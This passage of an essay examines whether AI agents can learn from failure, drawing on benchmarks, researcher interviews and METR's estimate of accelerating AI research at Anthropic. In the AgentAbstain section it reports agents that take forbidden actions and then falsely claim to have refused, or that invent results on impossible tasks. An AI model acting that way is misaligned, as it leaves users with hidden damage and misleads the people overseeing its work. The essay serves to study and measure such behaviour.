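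| What the agent does | Solvable version | Unsolvable version |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the task honestly | Success | Cannot happen unless the task is faulty |
| Stops and reports an obstacle | Premature stopping | Correct, if the obstacle is real |
| Works until the budget runs out | Failure despite persistence | Excess persistence |
| Breaks a rule or falsely claims success | Violation | Violation |

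*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The two versions in each pair differ by a single change to the request, the tools or the surroundings, and the agent should act on one and refuse the other. The main measure gives credit only when an agent handles both versions correctly, because an agent that stops equally often on both cannot tell them apart, however good its score on either one alone. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random with probability x gets both right with probability x(1 − x), which is never more than 25%.

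Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. Gemini acted correctly on 90.5% of the tasks it should have carried out and correctly held back on 65.4% of those it should not have. The figures for Opus were 76.5% and 79.0%, so a test that measured only completion would have put Gemini well ahead.

Across all models in the benchmark, agents held back and said so in 59.9% of the runs where they should have, and held back without explaining why in 17.8%. They went ahead in 19.7%. In the remaining 2.6%, they took a forbidden action and then claimed to have refused, which could leave a user with damage that nobody knows about.

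A model that notices an obstacle often still fails to respond to it properly. GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 84.4% of Chen and colleagues' impossible terminal tasks, but it also stopped properly, gave the right reason and avoided inventing a result in only 40.6% of the tasks.

These pairs are a limited guide to open problems. *AgentAbstain* checks whether the agent takes the required actions, but many of its solvable tasks are easy, so it provides little evidence of whether an agent gives up too soon on hard ones. The unsolvable versions also contain an obstacle that the agent can find, such as a missing record or a contradictory test. An unsolved conjecture may have no obstacle that the agent can find, in which case the agent has to judge from its failed attempts whether to try again.

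## Does general intelligence require these abilities?

Jerry Tworek, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's reasoning models, left the company to work on what models do after they fail. "If they fail, you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly," he said in a podcast. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* reports that he would not call a system AGI unless it could work through difficulties and get itself unstuck. Written out in full, the argument for a barrier has five steps:

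1. A generally intelligent system can solve hard problems that are new to it.
2. Most first attempts at such problems fail.
3. A system that solves them must therefore learn from its failures.
4. Current systems do this badly or not at all.
5. Present training methods cannot teach them to do it.

If all five are true, present methods will not lead to AGI, however much computing power developers add. Few people dispute that first attempts mostly fail. Even the model behind OpenAI's October release made no reported progress on about 91% of its problems. But how hard a problem is depends on the solver. A stronger model gets more problems right the first time, so it needs to recover less often unless it is given harder problems.

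### What definitions of AGI ask for

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill as efficiently as a human can. A learner that needs 500 tries where a person needs five does not qualify, even if it eventually succeeds. Since people can learn some skills only by trying and failing, this definition implies that an AGI must be able to correct itself. It also rules out replacing self-correction with blind restarts, provided that every restart counts as experience. Persistence counts for little under this definition, because a system that has to persist unusually long is inefficient.

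*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., October 2025) compares an AI system with a well-educated adult by adding up its scores on ten broad abilities, such as mathematics and visual processing. Persistence is not one of the ten. A small part of the reasoning score depends on inferring a hidden sorting rule from feedback, much as in the card-sorting test for perseveration. A tenth of the total score is for storing new information over the long term, and GPT-5 scored zero on it. A system could still earn a high total if it abandoned every problem it failed on the first attempt.

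Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it can derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity (*'It's Soon'*, The Free Press Journal, October 2026). The test measures only whether the system succeeds, not how. In practice, the problem is hard to solve on the first attempt. Einstein published a version of the theory with the wrong equations in 1913 and reached the right ones in November 1915. A machine could instead generate a million theories, but it would then have to recognise the right one, and few facts known in 1911 would help. The most useful was a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, but many wrong theories can be adjusted to match a single number.

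Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the usual definitions of AGI are misguided. He argued in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack most skills and learn them when they need them. He would aim for something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and learns each job by doing it. If AGI means a system of that kind, then by definition it must be able to learn from failure.

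### Two bugs and two students

Sutskever illustrates what current models lack with a programming example. A user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the user points this out, the model apologises and brings back the first bug. Running tests for both bugs after every change would expose the loop, but the model would still need to find a different fix that avoids both.

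He offered two explanations. Reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded, or developers may choose training tasks that resemble the benchmarks and teach skills that may not carry over to much else. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He thinks models resemble the first student and "generalize dramatically worse than people".

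Patel makes a related point about continual learning, which means that a model keeps learning after release. A junior researcher learns a way of thinking from a mentor's code and conversation, without a score for every exercise. Models need much more data, and developers have to build a set of scored tasks for each skill. Other critics say that planning and learning from video are also unsolved research problems.

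The forum essay *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* collects everyday examples of such failures in models from late 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI's o1 kept losing at tic-tac-toe to the same strategy within one conversation, even when its opponent urged it to try something new. Claude Sonnet 3.6 repeatedly said it had found the bug in a short program, but the changes it offered did not fix the program. GPT-4.5 called its 30-move solution to a sliding puzzle the shortest possible, but an online solver found one with 15 moves.

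The puzzle also shows that a model can fail to give an answer it is capable of finding. When the essay's author asked Claude how to approach such puzzles in general before giving it the pieces, Claude wrote a program that found the 15-move solution. Claude was already capable of using this method but had not done so without the general question, much like the models that corrected their errors after Tsui added the word "Wait".

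The author expected developers to fix these particular failures and said in advance that success on them would not count as evidence. That is reasonable, because a developer can train a model on any published puzzle, but it means that only tasks the developers have not seen can test the argument. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 nearly meet that condition, and leading scores on them rose from under 1% to 100% within a year. This is strong evidence against the claim that these systems cannot handle anything new, although the developers may have trained on similar games.

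### Easy questions, many times over

Another test of generalization, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), uses questions that most people find simple. It has 544 questions, in 136 families of four closely related ones. A typical question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each family begins with a question that at least one of five leading models got wrong in four tries, and that at least three of four people got right.

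The researchers ran each of 18 models six times on each question, without tools. They estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a family four times.

| Model | One try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
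| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. If their errors had fallen at random, the average would have been about 60%, so the errors must be concentrated on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, where more attempts are unlikely to help. The other half came from questions that a model sometimes got right, where more attempts can help.

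Failing one question was a poor predictor of failing the others in its family. When one of the 12 best models made an error in a family, it usually missed only one of the four questions. A model that lacked a skill altogether would tend to fail all four. These models have the skill but lose it when some detail changes. This brittle behaviour fits Sutskever's complaint about generalization. However, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, and in only 8% did a model answer the familiar version of a question instead of the one it was given.

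Nobody knows whether people pass this test, because the four people who tried each opening question answered it only once. They were right 90.8% of the time, after Kelly and colleagues had removed the questions that people found hardest. If a person's errors fell at random, someone with that accuracy would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. Human errors probably cluster too, so the real figure would be higher. But near-perfect consistency cannot be a requirement for general intelligence if people do not meet it either. People and models also have different weaknesses, as people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

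The results don't directly support the claim that models cannot learn from failure, because the models answer each question separately and get no feedback. But they show how quickly simple failures can disappear. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions, and the best of these models answered nearly all the questions correctly. Most of the questions remain private. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because on some questions only one of the original five models had failed.

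### Can training supply what is missing?

Reinforcement learning usually scores a run only at the end. Sutskever proposes fixing this with a *value function*, which estimates partway through a run how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece doesn't need to finish the game to know something went wrong. Similarly, a model that decides after a thousand steps that an approach is hopeless could learn at once not to choose it next time, even if every attempt fails.

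Patel objected that such estimates may be hard to learn, since a programmer often starts with a wrong idea, then goes back and changes it. A value function could penalize the detour that led to the solution. Sutskever thought deep learning could learn the estimates anyway. He also said that a value function only makes training faster, and that developers could get the same results more slowly without one.

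Poor generalization is more serious. If a model learns to recover only on tasks like those it trained on, more training tasks will never be enough, because developers cannot prepare it for every new problem. The available evidence is mixed. Froger and colleagues trained a model to work from messy histories on assistant tasks, and the benefit extended to software tasks. Tsui's examples from outside mathematics improved correction of mathematical errors. But the vision model that learned to persist also learned to repeat failed actions. These were small or mid-sized models, and the leading developers publish little about how they train models to recover from failure.

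Sutskever believes the problem is solvable. People learn mathematics and programming well, although evolution cannot have prepared them for either, so he infers that some general principle of learning remains to be found. He said he had ideas about it that he could not discuss. Tworek also sees a barrier that research can remove. According to The Decoder, he once thought that scaling up reinforcement learning would lead straight to AGI. He now thinks AGI also requires continuous learning and the ability to perceive images and sound as well as text, but he still expects it by 2029.

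### Substitutes for recovery

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that success requires learning from failure. A system can instead succeed through blind restarts, an outer program like AlphaEvolve, a proof checker, or notes carried into a fresh context, none of which requires the model itself to recover from an error within a run.

With enough of this help, a system can do very long tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that, as of March 1, 2026, public models in a good harness had a 50% chance of completing easily checked software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. One example is a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. Around that time, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon on METR's own tasks at about 12 hours. The Redwood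 estimate is one researcher's tentative judgement and covers only the kind of work that suits machines best. The task length for 90% success is much shorter.

Restarts become impractical when attempts are expensive or slow. A system with a 1% chance of success on each attempt needs 100 attempts on average, which cost $1,000 at $10 each. If each attempt is a laboratory experiment that takes a month, 100 in a row take more than eight years. Running them in parallel would save time but not money.

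An imperfect checker causes a less obvious problem. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also accepts a share e of the wrong ones. If each attempt is right with probability p, and the system restarts until the checker accepts something, the accepted answer is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)e).

If the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers (e = 1%), an accepted answer has a 92% chance of being correct when each attempt succeeds with probability p = 10%, a 50% chance when p is 1%, and a 9% chance when p is 0.1%. More attempts do not improve these odds, because false successes increase in proportion to real ones. A system that learns from its failures raises p, so it needs fewer attempts and its accepted answers are more likely to be correct. Restarts can replace learning on mathematical proofs because the proof checker Lean brings e close to zero. They would be a poor way to find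 general relativity in 1911, when a theory that matched Mercury's orbit could easily have been wrong.

Some work, such as METR's task of designing useful evaluations, has no automatic checker. A person can check the work instead, but then the system can move only as fast as that person reads. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and said that a fuller understanding needs much more work.

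A model's notes can contain only the lessons it has identified. If it misdiagnoses a failure, it will record the wrong explanation and pass it on to its successor.

### Whose ability is it?

A model that gives up easily may still succeed if a harness keeps restarting it. Whether the model or the harness persisted doesn't matter to someone who wants to know if a proof will appear by next year, but it matters for definitions of general intelligence such as ARC Prize's, which are about what the system can learn by itself.

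People also rely on substitutes for these abilities. A mathematician uses paper, colleagues and referees, and nobody concludes that the mathematician cannot reason, so it would be unfair to deny a machine a notebook. But a harness can contain the solution to the hard part of a problem. If an engineer studies a game, writes down its format and builds a search program for it, much of the ability to handle that game belongs to the engineer.

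A reasonable rule is to count a harness as part of the system if it works on the next problem without changes. If a person has to rebuild it, that person supplies part of the intelligence. François Chollet drew a similar line for ARC-AGI-3 when he accepted general memory settings but not harnesses built for the benchmark. By this rule, stored reasoning and automatic restarts count as the system's own. AlphaEvolve counts only in part, because a person must write a new scoring program for each problem. The program that GPT-6 Astra used to check its predictions against the game counts as the system's own, because GPT-6 Astra wrote it.

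A system with excellent notes could satisfy ARC Prize's definition without resolving Tworek's complaint that failure does not change a model's internal knowledge. The longest runs described here lasted days, so it is unknown whether notes are enough for years of learning in one job.

### Faster research at Anthropic

AI systems that recover badly from their own mistakes may still help developers overcome this limitation. If these systems speed up research, people may find the missing methods sooner.

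On November 5, 2026, METR published an assessment of such a speed-up at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

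Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that researchers must have sped up by more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Progress comes from computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double in pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, doubling the pace of algorithmic improvement takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra therefore roughly estimates that researchers sped up four- to ninefold, and perhaps tenfold once they have used up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold.

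A small experiment suggests the same. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. However, the experiment covered only one task, and participants could tell immediately whether a change worked by timing the program.

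Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration of AI R&D. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.) But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, along with most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the point that matters most here.

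The public findings are consistent with both sides of the argument. Progress has sped up, which weakens the prediction that it must stall, but the findings don't show that models recover well from failure. The scores cover well-specified tasks, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. The researchers who choose the direction and notice dead ends may be the ones who correct course after a failure.

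### Predictions and results

| Who | Prediction | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, November 2025 | A hundredfold increase in scale would not transform everything, so progress depends on research again | Progress at Anthropic sped up, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause |
| Tworek | AGI by 2029, with continuous learning as an added requirement | Not yet due |
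| Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research | AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026 | METR estimates about 2 at Anthropic |
| Cotra, November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds and simple extrapolation holds | Not yet due |

Greenblatt takes rapid progress seriously, yet his forecast, which Mowshowitz records, was too low. Mowshowitz adds that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. So far, the people who see no barrier have underestimated the pace of progress.

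Sutskever predicted that new methods would matter more than scale, and his prediction has held up better than the rapid progress might suggest. Anthropic's findings are compatible with it, but they do not show that anyone has found the general principle of learning he has in mind. He also did not name anything an outsider could measure to tell whether someone has.

Tworek's objection is easier to test because it concerns what a model does after failing. By October 2026, practice had begun to help the leading models in Epoch AI's board game, but only modestly. A system that improved as much over ten games as a person does would answer his objection on that task. Epoch AI's comparison includes no human players, so it cannot be used to measure how far the models are from that.
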